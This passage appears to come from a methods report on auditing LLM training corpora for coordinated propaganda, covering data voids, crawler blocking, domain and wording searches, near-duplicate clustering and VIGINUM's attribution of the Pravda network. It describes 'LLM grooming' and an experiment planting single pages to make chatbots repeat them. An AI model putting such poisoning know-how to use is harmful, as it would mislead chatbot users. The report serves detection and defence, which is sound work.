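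Researchers have tried only parts of this procedure on training data. Wettig and colleagues sorted a corpus into broad topics, and DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from known propaganda networks. No published audit appears to have chosen topics from real user questions, counted the credible independent sources on each, tracked those counts across crawls or ranked topics by demand relative to supply. Nobody knows how many dominated topics the ranking would catch. It would also produce false alarms when many people ask about a subject that few sources cover but nobody has manipulated. An auditor could use the ranking to choose which topics to check for coordinated sources, but would have to do that checking separately.

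### Why crawls lack credible text

A topic can have few sources in a corpus even when people have written about it. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd treats knowledge that is not publicly available in machine-readable form as a kind of ignorance that leaves search engines vulnerable. Newspapers increasingly add to this problem by blocking crawlers.

They mostly do so with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers a site disallows and which pages they should not visit. Compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) collected these files from 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. They looked for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one of these crawlers from the whole site, compared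 with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 crawlers on average, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites.

For pretraining corpora, the most important crawler on the list is Common Crawl's CCBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues traced its treatment through archived copies of the files:

| Date | Reputable sites barring CCBot | Misinformation sites barring CCBot |
|---|---:|---:|
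| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

The survey found 3,299 reputable and 672 misinformation sites in operation, including those without a robots.txt file, a ratio of 4.9 to 1. If the May 2025 rates apply to the sites that have the file, about 1,760 reputable and 660 misinformation sites remain open to CCBot, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. This rough estimate counts sites rather than pages. The effect on a particular topic could be much larger or smaller, depending on which newspapers covered it.

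Most of the change came in the four months after September 2023. Common Crawl's older archives still hold what it collected before then, so the losses should fall mainly on recent events. A topic can also have many sources in search results but few in the corpus, because a site can allow Google's search crawler and block CCBot. An auditor can check for this by finding credible articles through a search engine and looking up their addresses in Common Crawl's table. A developer could license articles the crawler missed, but if none exist, someone has to write them.

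The robots.txt figures probably overstate the difference in access for some crawlers. Some sites refuse requests from any visitor that identifies itself as a particular crawler, whatever their robots.txt file allows. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. The figures were 18.0% and 10.2% under an older Anthropic name. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot or check what any training corpus contained, and their list of sites is mostly English.

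Paywalls have a similar effect, because a crawler without a subscription may get only a headline and an opening paragraph. The study did not measure paywalls. It also did not separate state media from other unreliable sites, so its figures are only indirect evidence about propaganda. State media do have more reason to allow crawling, because a government that funds an outlet to spread its views gains from every copy, while a subscription newspaper loses income if others can read its work for free.

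### Grooming or a lack of alternatives

Data voids are central to the dispute over why chatbots cite the Pravda network. NewsGuard blames LLM grooming, while Alyukov and colleagues blame a lack of better sources.

On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions in English from Manchester and Bern. They asked each question four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were general questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

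Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used it to support the claim, while most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The main argument for the void explanation is how the citations were distributed. The five questions on obscure details produced 20 and NewsGuard's questions produced 14, but the general questions produced none in 96 answers. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

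They also criticise NewsGuard's audit, which found a rate of 33%. They argue that NewsGuard chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, did not publish all its questions or its coding rules, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. UTS agreed with them after an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot identified two claims from NewsGuard's audit as false, though its commentary calls the test anecdotal.

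The evidence for the void explanation is weaker than the 416 answers suggest. The contrast between obscure and familiar claims depends on only three general questions. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda sites, Grok produced six, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none, so the result may reflect Copilot's search system as much as the web. A lack of better sources may explain why Copilot cited Pravda, but the citations cannot show where Gemini's errors came from, and Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made things up, because several gave the same false answers and none invented web addresses, but they did not test this.

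A model that learned Pravda's claims in pretraining could repeat them without citing anything, so the absence of citations on general questions is weak evidence against grooming through training data.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts both explanations. It attributes some chatbot errors to false stories so widespread that they appear in ordinary searches, and others to deliberate grooming. The American Sunlight Project's researchers restated their case in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They wrote that the evidence shows the network engaging in grooming, but still described influencing chatbots as a "potential intent".

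Guerra and colleagues' experiment supports the view that an operator can deliberately exploit a void without flooding the web. They published a single page for each of their 56 voids and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions about them. The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when the page was on an established site or the researchers had submitted it to Google. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the content carried a warning. But the questions contained the invented terms, the topics had almost no competing pages, and the chatbots found the content through live search. The experiment does not show that the Pravda network works this way.

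Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets topics with few independent sources. It mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and they would expect an operator looking for such topics to concentrate on obscure claims. A corpus audit could test this by comparing the network's output on each topic with the number of independent sources. If the network copies a far larger share of Telegram and state media stories than usual when a topic has few sources, that would suggest targeting. If it copies about the same share on every topic, it may dominate obscure topics only because few others write about them.

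The network's share of the topic is the same in either case, and a developer still has to decide what to do about it. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages from search results does not work, because new ones soon replace them unless someone publishes something better. Deleting the pages from a training corpus lasts longer, at least until the next crawl, but it leaves the model with almost nothing on the topic. A chatbot that then searches the web for an answer may find the same pages.

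## Searching the corpus for networks that have already been identified

The quickest way to find coordinated text in a corpus is to look for networks that investigators have already exposed. An auditor can check pages against a list of a network's domains or against a reference collection of its known texts. Matching domains takes far less compute, but it finds only pages on the network's own sites, while matching text can find copies on other sites.

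### Counting pages by domain

In a domain search, a program compares the address of each document with a list of suspect domains and counts the matches. The search doesn't require the documents' text, so Common Crawl's table of captured pages is enough. The list usually comes from an existing investigation, such as VIGINUM's report on the Pravda network, or from a database of media outlets. The program should check only the part of the address that names the site, because the rest can contain another site's domain. For example, a sharing link includes the address of the page it shares, so a search of the whole address could attribute the link to the wrong publisher.

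The simplest version of this search checks only whether each domain appears at all. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, looked in Common Crawl for 326 domains, including Chinese government websites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. This is enough for their purpose, which was to show that models trained on Common Crawl have probably been trained on text from sites that follow Chinese censorship rules. It is very little evidence about dominance, because a site with one captured page counts the same as a site with a million.

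DFRLab counted 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl's whole archive as of November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. Much of this growth occurred because the crawler began taking many more pages from the domain in November 2024, probably after the domain rose in the crawler's ranking. The site is also easy to crawl, since its robots.txt file points to a sitemap that lists the addresses of articles across the site. The sitemap indicates that the site's output grew much faster than the number of archived pages.

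The crawler also captured nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. Many Glassbridge sites are in the archive too, but when DFRLab opened several of their pages, it found no article text because the articles load through scripts. A count from the address table would have recorded each of these empty pages as Chinese propaganda. The paid press releases on Glassbridge domains don't depend on scripts and were readable, so one network can have both empty and full pages. An auditor should open a sample of the hits before reporting a total.

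DFRLab concludes that such a concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The counts do not establish this, because DFRLab did not measure which subjects the pages covered or how much other people wrote about those subjects. Forty thousand pages would be only 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion, and these pages accumulated over many crawls. The inference is reasonable for obscure topics, but DFRLab's own memorisation tests are a reason for caution, because they failed to extract any Reliable Russian News text from a large model.

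### State media in filtered corpora

The largest domain search so far covers filtered corpora instead of the raw crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, started from State Media Monitor, a database that grades state and public media companies by how far governments control them. The database lists outlets without their web addresses, so the researchers had a language model propose addresses and checked each one by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses in 173 countries. They extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2. After they dropped the smallest countries and languages, 118 million pages from 136 countries remained.

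The same article can appear several times in that total, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave 58 million articles. Li and colleagues keep the larger figure because training a model on FineWeb would include the repeated copies.

State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, and much larger shares in some other languages. The table gives the share of all FineWeb-2 pages that came from state media and the share that came from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The second share is the product of two of the published percentages.

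| Language | All state media | Controlled outlets only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The shares for Russian and Chinese were only 1.0% and 0.2%, because so much other text exists in those languages. The Norwegian figure comes entirely from editorially independent broadcasters, so an auditor should not treat "state media" as a synonym for propaganda. A row can also combine outlets from several governments. Outlets from opposing governments can both count as controlled, since State Media Monitor reclassified the United States Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, as controlled in 2025.

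Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the late rise came from a several-fold drop in independent broadcasters' page counts after late 2024, which the researchers attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same twelve years, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise in controlled outlets' share of state media pages, from 33% to 82%.

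Unlike DFRLab, the researchers also divided part of the material by topic, grouping individual factual statements extracted from Russian and Ukrainian controlled media. In English, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most of ten topics concerning Crimea, including the 2014 referendum and the Kerch Strait bridge. Ukrainian outlets had a larger share, 21.2%, on the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body. Li and colleagues note that the Russian collection was about 50 times larger, with 215,984 articles against 4,066, so a lopsided result was almost certain. In the two countries' own languages, where the collections were closer in size, Russian outlets supplied 64.6% of the statements on the referendum and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of those on the Mejlis.

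The 95% to 99% figures do not measure dominance, because the denominator contains only two governments' media. It excludes newspapers, encyclopedias, academic writing and everything else in the corpus about Crimea, which may well be most of the text.

### How a domain list can count too much

Searching for the Pravda network by name can overcount it, because unrelated sites also have "pravda" in their addresses. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi first searched for any address containing "pravda", then compiled 306 domains from published lists of the network's sites. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for these domains and found 1,966,501 matches in 2024 alone. He did not analyse English documents because he lacked the computing power.

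Several details suggest that the list included ordinary newspapers. *Pravda* is also a long-established Slovak daily, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is a well-known independent news site in Ukraine. Ukrainian and Slovak each made up 34% of the matching documents. The search also found 879,992 documents from 2020, three years before the network launched its first portals under the Pravda name. When Brandizzi compared the texts with typical propaganda phrases, he judged only about 2.68% of them to be "hardcore propaganda".

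Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company Nvidia. He found 6,920 matching documents in its low-quality part, or 2 per million, and 21,998 in its high-quality part, or 30 per million. He suspects that quality filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda. He may be right, but a filter that favours well-edited news would produce the same pattern if many of the matches were from real newspapers. If 2.68% of the Nemotron matches were propaganda, that would be about 775 of the 28,918 documents. The real number could be quite different, since filtering may have changed the proportion of propaganda among the matches.

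Reading a few dozen pages from each of the largest contributing domains would quickly catch this kind of error. The error matters more for a topic audit than for a corpus total, because a misclassified newspaper is added to the coordinated sources and removed from the independent ones.

### Searching by shared wording

A text-overlap search compares every document in the corpus, regardless of its web address, with a reference collection of known coordinated texts and flags the documents that share long stretches of wording with them. A topic's match rate is the share of its documents that the search flags. This rate is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare it with a baseline rate, which is the match rate for the whole corpus or for topics that nobody has much reason to manipulate.

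The most thorough published example is the first of six studies that Waight, Yang and colleagues reported in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched the 189,486,611 Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, whether or not the outlet admits it.

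The search used two reference sets. The first had 530,694 newspaper articles, published from 2012 to 2022 in both party and commercial papers. Some of the researchers had earlier identified these articles, in a collection of about ten million, as following a script from a central state body. The second set had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping and carries approved news. Removing duplicates and cleaning the text left 423,134 scripted articles and 198,693 from the app. The scripted articles were identified by prediction, so some may not have followed a script.

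The project's website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes the procedure. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program divided each document into words and listed every run of five consecutive words. Two articles about a party congress will share many words, but they seldom share many five-word runs unless one copied the other, both copied a third text, or both used a stock phrase. The program scored each corpus document's similarity to every reference article and kept the highest score. A document counted as a match if that score was at least 0.2, a cut-off the researchers chose after two assistants had judged sample pairs for signs of copying.

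The search flagged more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was higher, 2.1%, in mC4, one of the five web collections that make up CulturaX. For documents containing political keywords, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, with the highest rate, nearly 15 times the overall one, for plenary sessions of the party's Central Committee. Documents about soccer and the weather, which Waight and colleagues chose as subjects with little political control, matched at about the overall rate. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, because widespread copying among websites in China should have raised the soccer and weather rates too. That reasoning holds only if the reference sets also included copied sports and weather reports.

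The researchers tested that possibility indirectly with a larger and more ordinary collection of 7,227,128 articles from Xinhua, the biggest state news agency, and 89,793 transcripts from the evening television news. To save computing time, they compared these with a random 5% of the corpus. Political documents again matched more often than others, but match rates were higher throughout, including for soccer and weather, because Xinhua also covers those subjects. A reference collection of general state news thus matches a lot of text that nobody scripted for political reasons. An auditor who has only such a collection should put more weight on the gap between topics than on the match rates themselves.

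For comparison, Waight and colleagues ran the search with 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, a slightly larger reference collection than the state-coordinated set. Only 0.13% of the corpus matched.

The keyword definitions may have raised the political rates. A document counted towards the plenary sessions only if it contained all three of the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". Formal reports probably use all three more often than bloggers do, although official media also shorten the meeting's name. The keyword for Xi Jinping was just his name, so it should be less prone to this bias. Even the highest rate leaves about three-quarters of the documents unmatched, though Waight and colleagues believe their reference sets capture only part of the state's direct influence and almost none of its indirect influence.

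### What a cut-off of 0.2 catches and misses

The score is the cosine similarity of the two documents. The calculation is easiest to follow if each text is treated as the set of its distinct five-word sequences, ignoring how often each one occurs. For an article with the set *A* and a page with the set *B*, the similarity is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / √(|*A*| × |*B*|),

where |*A*| is the number of sequences in *A* and |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number that both texts contain. The value is 0 when they share nothing and 1 when the sets are identical.

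An article with 400 distinct sequences and a page with 500 must share at least 90 sequences to match, because 0.2 × √(400 × 500) is about 89.4. A single copied passage of 94 words, a little under a quarter of the article, would be enough. The rule is deliberately loose because a crawled page often includes menus, advertisements and other stories, and a stricter rule would miss many real copies.

The same formula gives long pages lower scores. If a page contains the whole 400-sequence article, the number in common is 400 and the similarity reduces to √(400 / |*B*|). This falls below 0.2 once the page has more than 10,000 sequences, so a longer page cannot match that article. In general, a page can match a complete article only if it has no more than 25 times as many sequences. If the page contains only half of the 400-sequence article, the limit drops from 10,000 sequences to 2,500.

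| Page compared with a 400-sequence article | Sequences on page | In common | Similarity | Match? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| News page with a copied passage | 500 | 90 | 0.201 | Yes |
| The same page with one sequence fewer in common | 500 | 89 | 0.199 | No |
| Forum thread with the full article | 10,000 | 400 | 0.200 | Yes |
| Longer thread with the full article | 12,000 | 400 | 0.183 | No |
| Digest copied from ten such articles | 400 | 40 | 0.100 | No |

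The digest in the last row is entirely copied, but only a tenth of its sequences come from each article. The procedure compares a document with one reference article at a time, so the digest's highest score is 0.1. The procedure also misses very short pages, because a page with fewer than 16 distinct sequences (about 20 words) cannot reach 0.2 against this article even if every word comes from it.

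An auditor can reduce these errors by changing the measure. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the length of the article alone gives 100% for both forum threads, but any long page quoting a very short notice would also score 100%. Dividing by the length of the page, and comparing the page with the whole reference collection at once, would catch the digest, but stock phrases scattered across thousands of articles would then add up to false matches. Splitting long pages into sections before the comparison is probably the safest change, since it keeps the original measure and removes most of the length penalty.

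Wording searches also need more computing than domain searches. Comparing each of the 189.5 million documents with each of the roughly 622,000 cleaned reference articles would take about 118 trillion comparisons. An auditor can avoid most of that work by indexing the sequences in the reference articles and scoring only the pairs that share at least one sequence.

### Why most of the matches were on unlisted sites

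Waight and colleagues checked where the matching documents came from. They reduced the 12,986 mainland entries in a commercial catalogue of Chinese digital media to 3,383 news websites, then added every address on the government's gov.cn domain. Two of the five collections in CulturaX lack reliable addresses, so this analysis covers only the other three, which contain 141.1 million documents.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on these known government or news sites, though that is higher than the 7.64% share among all documents. Applying the overall match rate of 1.64% to the 141.1 million documents gives roughly the following breakdown, in millions.

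| | Matches state-coordinated text | Does not match |
|---|---:|---:|
| On a known government or news site | 0.28 | 10.5 |
| On any other site | 2.03 | 128.3 |

If a developer deleted every page on the listed sites to remove scripted text, the corpus would lose nearly 11 million documents, only about 3% of which match the reference articles, and would keep about 88% of the matching documents. Judged against the text search, the list has a precision of about 3% and a recall of about 12%. The precision is low partly because the list covers all known news sites, and a list of one covert network's domains would include far fewer unrelated pages. Low recall is the more general problem. Longer lists would help somewhat, and Waight and colleagues think 12.2% is probably a lower bound because their list may have missed some official sites.

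Adding the domains with the most matching documents to a list would not help much either, because the top ten had 21,393 between them, less than 1% of all matches. Six of the ten belonged to party or state bodies, including Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and the party's Beijing committee. The other four were an internet company's news site, a site for reading fiction, and the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. No list of propaganda outlets would include the machinery manufacturer, but its site had as many matching documents as the *People's Daily* site.

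In the study, government domains supplied 1.65% of the documents with usable addresses, close to the 1.64% that matched scripted text. These are mostly different documents, since about 88% of the matches were on neither a known government site nor a known news site. Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese state media is 0.2%, but they used a different corpus and their list covers media companies, not government offices, so the gap between 0.2% and 1.64% cannot be attributed to copying alone.

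Deduplication can make a domain search miss text from a listed publisher. If a corpus keeps only one copy of each article, that copy may come from an aggregator's site. The text is then still in the training data, but a search for the original publisher's domain won't find it.

Russian material is also copied onto other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish group CheckFirst, found Wikipedia pages and posts on X that cited Pravda domains, as well as the network's claims reposted there. A list of Pravda domains would miss a Wikipedia article that repeats such a claim, because its address is on wikipedia.org. Propaganda also remained in the Russian data of Bergmanis and colleagues after blacklisting, even though they had examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183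 search results in nine languages, criticises labelling texts by their source. Its annotators judged whether each document supported a particular Russian narrative, which can differ from who published it.

### When a match is not a coordinated source

A match shows that a document shares wording with the Chinese state, and several kinds of publisher can produce such a document. Waight and colleagues propose two main ways this wording gets into Common Crawl. Some comes from newspapers that have to carry government scripts. They think it more often comes from official phrases that spread across the Chinese internet without any direct order, as when a company or a local office adopts the standard language for a political subject. News outlets outside China may also quote scripted articles.

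The matches fit the second route better. Most were not reprints and shared only some passages with a reference article. When assistants compared the subjects of paired texts, they most often found that at least one text had no central subject, typically because the corpus document was a web page with several unrelated items. For example, a machinery company's page might match because of a paragraph of official language below the product descriptions.

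Waight and colleagues wanted to know how much state-authored language reaches training data, so for their purposes a paragraph on a company's website counts as much as one in a newspaper. An auditor measuring dominance has to be stricter, because in the working share, *n* / (*n* + *m*), *n* counts documents from coordinated or spam sources and *m* counts independent ones. A company that borrows an official slogan takes no direction from anyone, so including its page in *n* would overstate the number of coordinated publishers. But if the relevant text is a copy, the page doesn't belong in *m* either, because it is not independent evidence.

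A sensible compromise is to sort a sample of each topic's matches by hand. Uncredited reprints of coordinated articles can count toward *n*. Credited quotations and stray official phrases need a separate line, so that readers can see how including them changes the share. A sample of twenty or thirty pages per topic is often enough to show which kind is most common, but too small to give a precise percentage.

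### Running both searches on one topic

Domain and wording searches produce different errors, so using both is more informative than using either alone. An auditor can begin with the domain list because searching for it takes little effort. For each topic, the hits give a first estimate of the network's own pages, and their text can serve as the reference collection for the wording search. The reference collection is easy to build for the Pravda network because CheckFirst maintains a public dashboard of the network's articles and the portals' sitemaps list many more.

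The reference collection should include text in every language the network publishes in. A French copy of a Pravda article will match the French version on the network's own portal, but not the Russian original. Matching would still miss independent translations of the Russian text and paraphrased copies.

The Pravda portals copy text from other outlets, so a page that matches one of their articles may have taken the text directly from TASS. The wording search can show that the page repeats Russian state-coordinated text, but not that the network was involved. Publication dates and credits sometimes show whether it was. When they don't, the page should be counted under Russian state-coordinated text in general rather than under the network.

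The auditor should then publish four counts for each topic, as in the table above: pages on listed sites with and without matching text, and pages on other sites with and without it. Pages on listed sites without matching text may be harmless local news, or they may be articles missing from the reference collection. The auditor should read matching pages on other sites most closely. If the same few unlisted domains repeatedly host uncredited copies, they may belong to ordinary copyists or to parts of the network that investigators have not yet found.

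## Finding coordinated sites that no list names

An auditor who has no list of suspect domains and no reference texts can still compare the pages in a corpus with each other. Sites run by the same operator tend to publish the same text, often at the same time, and usually share a template and a few servers. Unrelated sites can also share any of these features, so the auditor has to judge how unusual each similarity is.

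### Near-identical text

Nobody can compare every page in a large corpus with every other, because a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. MinHash reduces each page to a short list of numbers, and locality-sensitive hashing uses those numbers to pick out the pairs worth comparing. Many developers already use the two together for deduplication.

The program first splits each page into overlapping word sequences. Five-word sequences are common, but three-word sequences make a shorter example. Suppose page A reads "Council confirms secret laboratory near the river" and page B reads "Mayor confirms secret laboratory near the river". Each page has five sequences, four of which appear on both pages. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both pages, which is 4/6, or 0.67.

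The program then applies a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any text into a number that looks random. It keeps only the lowest number for each page and repeats the process with other hash functions. The numbers below are invented.

| Sequence | Found on | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| council confirms secret | A | 52 | 8 | 71 | 40 |
| mayor confirms secret | B | 33 | 47 | 64 | 90 |
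| confirms secret laboratory | A and B | 17 | 60 | 25 | 58 |
| secret laboratory near | A and B | 84 | 31 | 92 | 12 |
| laboratory near the | A and B | 45 | 76 | 39 | 67 |
| near the river | A and B | 70 | 22 | 88 | 35 |
| **Lowest on page A** | | 17 | 8 | 25 | 12 |
| **Lowest on page B** | | 17 | 22 | 25 | 12 |

The lowest numbers agree for three of the four functions, so the estimated similarity is 0.75. This works because each of the six sequences is equally likely to get the lowest number. If a shared sequence gets it, both pages keep that number. Otherwise, only one page has it, and the pages' lowest numbers differ. The chance of agreement is therefore 4/6, the same as the Jaccard similarity. With 100 functions, the estimate would usually be within about 0.05 of the true value.

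Locality-sensitive hashing divides the list of numbers into bands. With 100 numbers in 20 bands of five, the program compares two pages only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. For two pages with similarity *s*, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰.

The chance that the program selects a pair for comparison is over 99.9% at a similarity of 0.8, 47% at 0.5, 5% at 0.3 and 0.02% at 0.1, so the program skips nearly all unrelated pairs. It then calculates the exact similarity of the selected pairs and discards those below a chosen cut-off.

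Settings that suit deduplication can be too strict for an audit. If a 400-sequence article appears in full on a page with 1,200 sequences, the similarity is only 0.33 and the program has an 8% chance of comparing the two. Using 50 bands of two numbers raises that chance to 99.7%, but the program would also compare about 40% of pairs with a similarity of 0.1. Long pages also lower similarity scores in the five-word cosine search, and splitting them into sections helps with both searches.

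### Joining sites into clusters

The auditor can then build a graph in which each point is a site and a line joins any two sites with near-identical pages. A sensible weight for each line is the share of the smaller site's pages that have a near-copy on the other site. Suppose four portals have 200 pages each and any two of them share 150, so each line between them has a weight of 0.75. A newspaper with 20,000 pages shares 12 with one of the portals, so that line has a weight of 0.06. Removing every line below 0.3 disconnects the newspaper from the portals, which stay connected to each other.

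The simplest way to extract clusters is to group two sites whenever a path of remaining lines connects them. But a single aggregator that copies from two unrelated networks would merge both networks into one cluster. Community-detection algorithms can avoid this by looking for groups with far more lines inside them than between them. Their results depend on the settings, so it is safest to try several cut-offs and keep the clusters that appear under most of them.

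Very small sites and boilerplate can create false connections. One shared page gives a three-page site a weight of 0.33, so the auditor should also require a minimum number of shared pages, such as ten. Cookie notices and other passages that appear on thousands of sites should not count. Building the graph from everything the sites publish also helps, even when the audit concerns one topic. Sites that share text on sport, crime and foreign policy are more likely to have a common source than sites that share two articles about a referendum.

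All of this has to happen before deduplication, which deletes the copies. If forty sites carry the same article and the corpus keeps one copy, the evidence connecting the sites disappears.

Deduplication can also change the apparent mix of sites. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe an open corpus for almost 200 languages. For most languages, they removed near-copies across the whole corpus, not just within each crawl or collection as in the previous version. The number of language datasets that took at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 in the previous version to seven in the new one. They still deduplicated the English, Russian and Chinese data one crawl at a time, so copies from different crawls can remain.

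Some corpora record the size of the group of near-copies to which each surviving document belonged. The Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, is one example. The group size can show that a text was widespread but not which sites carried it, so an auditor has to go back to the crawl to identify them.

### Synchronised publication

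Two sites that publish the same article within minutes of each other probably got it from the same source. Timing means little without matching text, because any two busy news sites will have articles from the same hour. Even with matching text, close timing is weak evidence of common control, since hundreds of newspapers can publish an agency story as soon as it arrives. Repeated timing patterns are more useful, especially when news events don't explain them.

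VIGINUM found such a pattern in the Telegram channels of the Pravda network's French and English portals. The French channel never posted more than nine items in an hour, and the English one did so only twice, posting ten each time. This shared limit suggests that both used the same scheduling program. In a second report, VIGINUM noted that the Facebook pages attached to the network's older portals for Russian localities all stopped posting on 17 March 2020. The last post on each page linked to the same message from the page of another portal, crimea-news.com. This is much stronger evidence than a shared posting limit, because unrelated page owners would have little reason to stop together after sharing the same message.

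Common Crawl's table lacks publication dates, but some web page addresses contain them. The Pravda portals put the date in each address, followed by what looks like a running article number. In the addresses VIGINUM lists for the French portal, the number rises from 38669 on 7 November 2023 to 48627 on 1 January 2024. If it counts articles, the portal published about 180 a day, a rate an auditor could estimate from two captured pages.

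### Shared templates, servers and accounts

A site's code and hosting can connect it to other sites even when they share no text. Common Crawl's raw archive files, unlike extracted text, include each page's HTML, HTTP headers and server IP address, so an auditor can use them to look for many of these connections years later.

VIGINUM's Portal Kombat investigation started with one site, pravda-fr.com. Four other sites had similar names, the same HTML structure, design and external links, and the same IP address on a Russian server. Four of the five domains dated from 24 June 2023. The German domain was older, but its first article was published on 23 June 2023.

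The five Pravda sites resembled the 41 portals for Ukrainian towns. All 41 portals had the letters "ZOV", a Russian pro-war slogan, in the same element of their source code. They also had the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, as the five Pravda sites. Investigators can turn a favicon into a number with a hash function and search for other sites whose favicons produce the same number.

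The 41 portals used three IP addresses that began with 178.21.15. VIGINUM requested pravda-fr.com from each of the 255 possible addresses in that range and found the site at the one ending in 85. Both groups were also in the same autonomous system, a block of the internet run by one operator, here the Russian hosting company Reg.ru. VIGINUM concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that the two groups belonged to the same infrastructure.

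Hosting with Reg.ru would prove almost nothing by itself, because the company has many unrelated customers. A shared favicon is better evidence if it is custom-made, but it is no evidence if it comes with a popular website template. The conclusion that the sites are coordinated is persuasive because they share several unusual features.

VIGINUM then used the IP addresses to find the 147 older portals. The portals had similar designs, sections and outgoing links, and some of their servers sent the same E-Tag, a label for a particular version of a file. VIGINUM was more cautious here, writing that the similarities suggested a common administrator.

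Registration dates were further evidence of coordination. Twenty-five of the sites were registered on 2 December 2013, each less than three minutes after the last, and another 30 were registered within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. Bulk registration points to one buyer, though domain traders also buy names in bulk.

The second report named TigerWeb, a web developer in Simferopol, Crimea. Archived copies of some older portals had its logo next to the Russian words for "development and technical support", and even older copies had an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's own website had a list of cities, where "Luhansk" linked to a page about lugansk-news.ru, one of the 41 portals. This is strong evidence that TigerWeb built and ran the sites, but it doesn't show who paid for them. VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb could be working for an unknown client.

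VIGINUM also compared the network with Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. Both networks added few sites between late 2013 and late 2018. This is weak evidence of a connection, because Shevchenko worked for another company during part of that period, and VIGINUM could not confirm a direct link.

Investigators often also use analytics and advertising identifiers. These are account codes that a site's owner puts in its pages so that a service such as Google Analytics can send visitor statistics to the right account. A shared code usually means a shared account, which is better evidence than a shared server. But the account may belong to a web agency with many clients, and some sites accidentally copy another site's code along with its template.

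Lists based on infrastructure also go out of date. VIGINUM's first report covered Pravda sites in five languages, and EDMO later described a Romanian-language portal in the same network. An auditor who records the known portals' favicon, source code and server details can search for new portals instead of waiting for another investigation.

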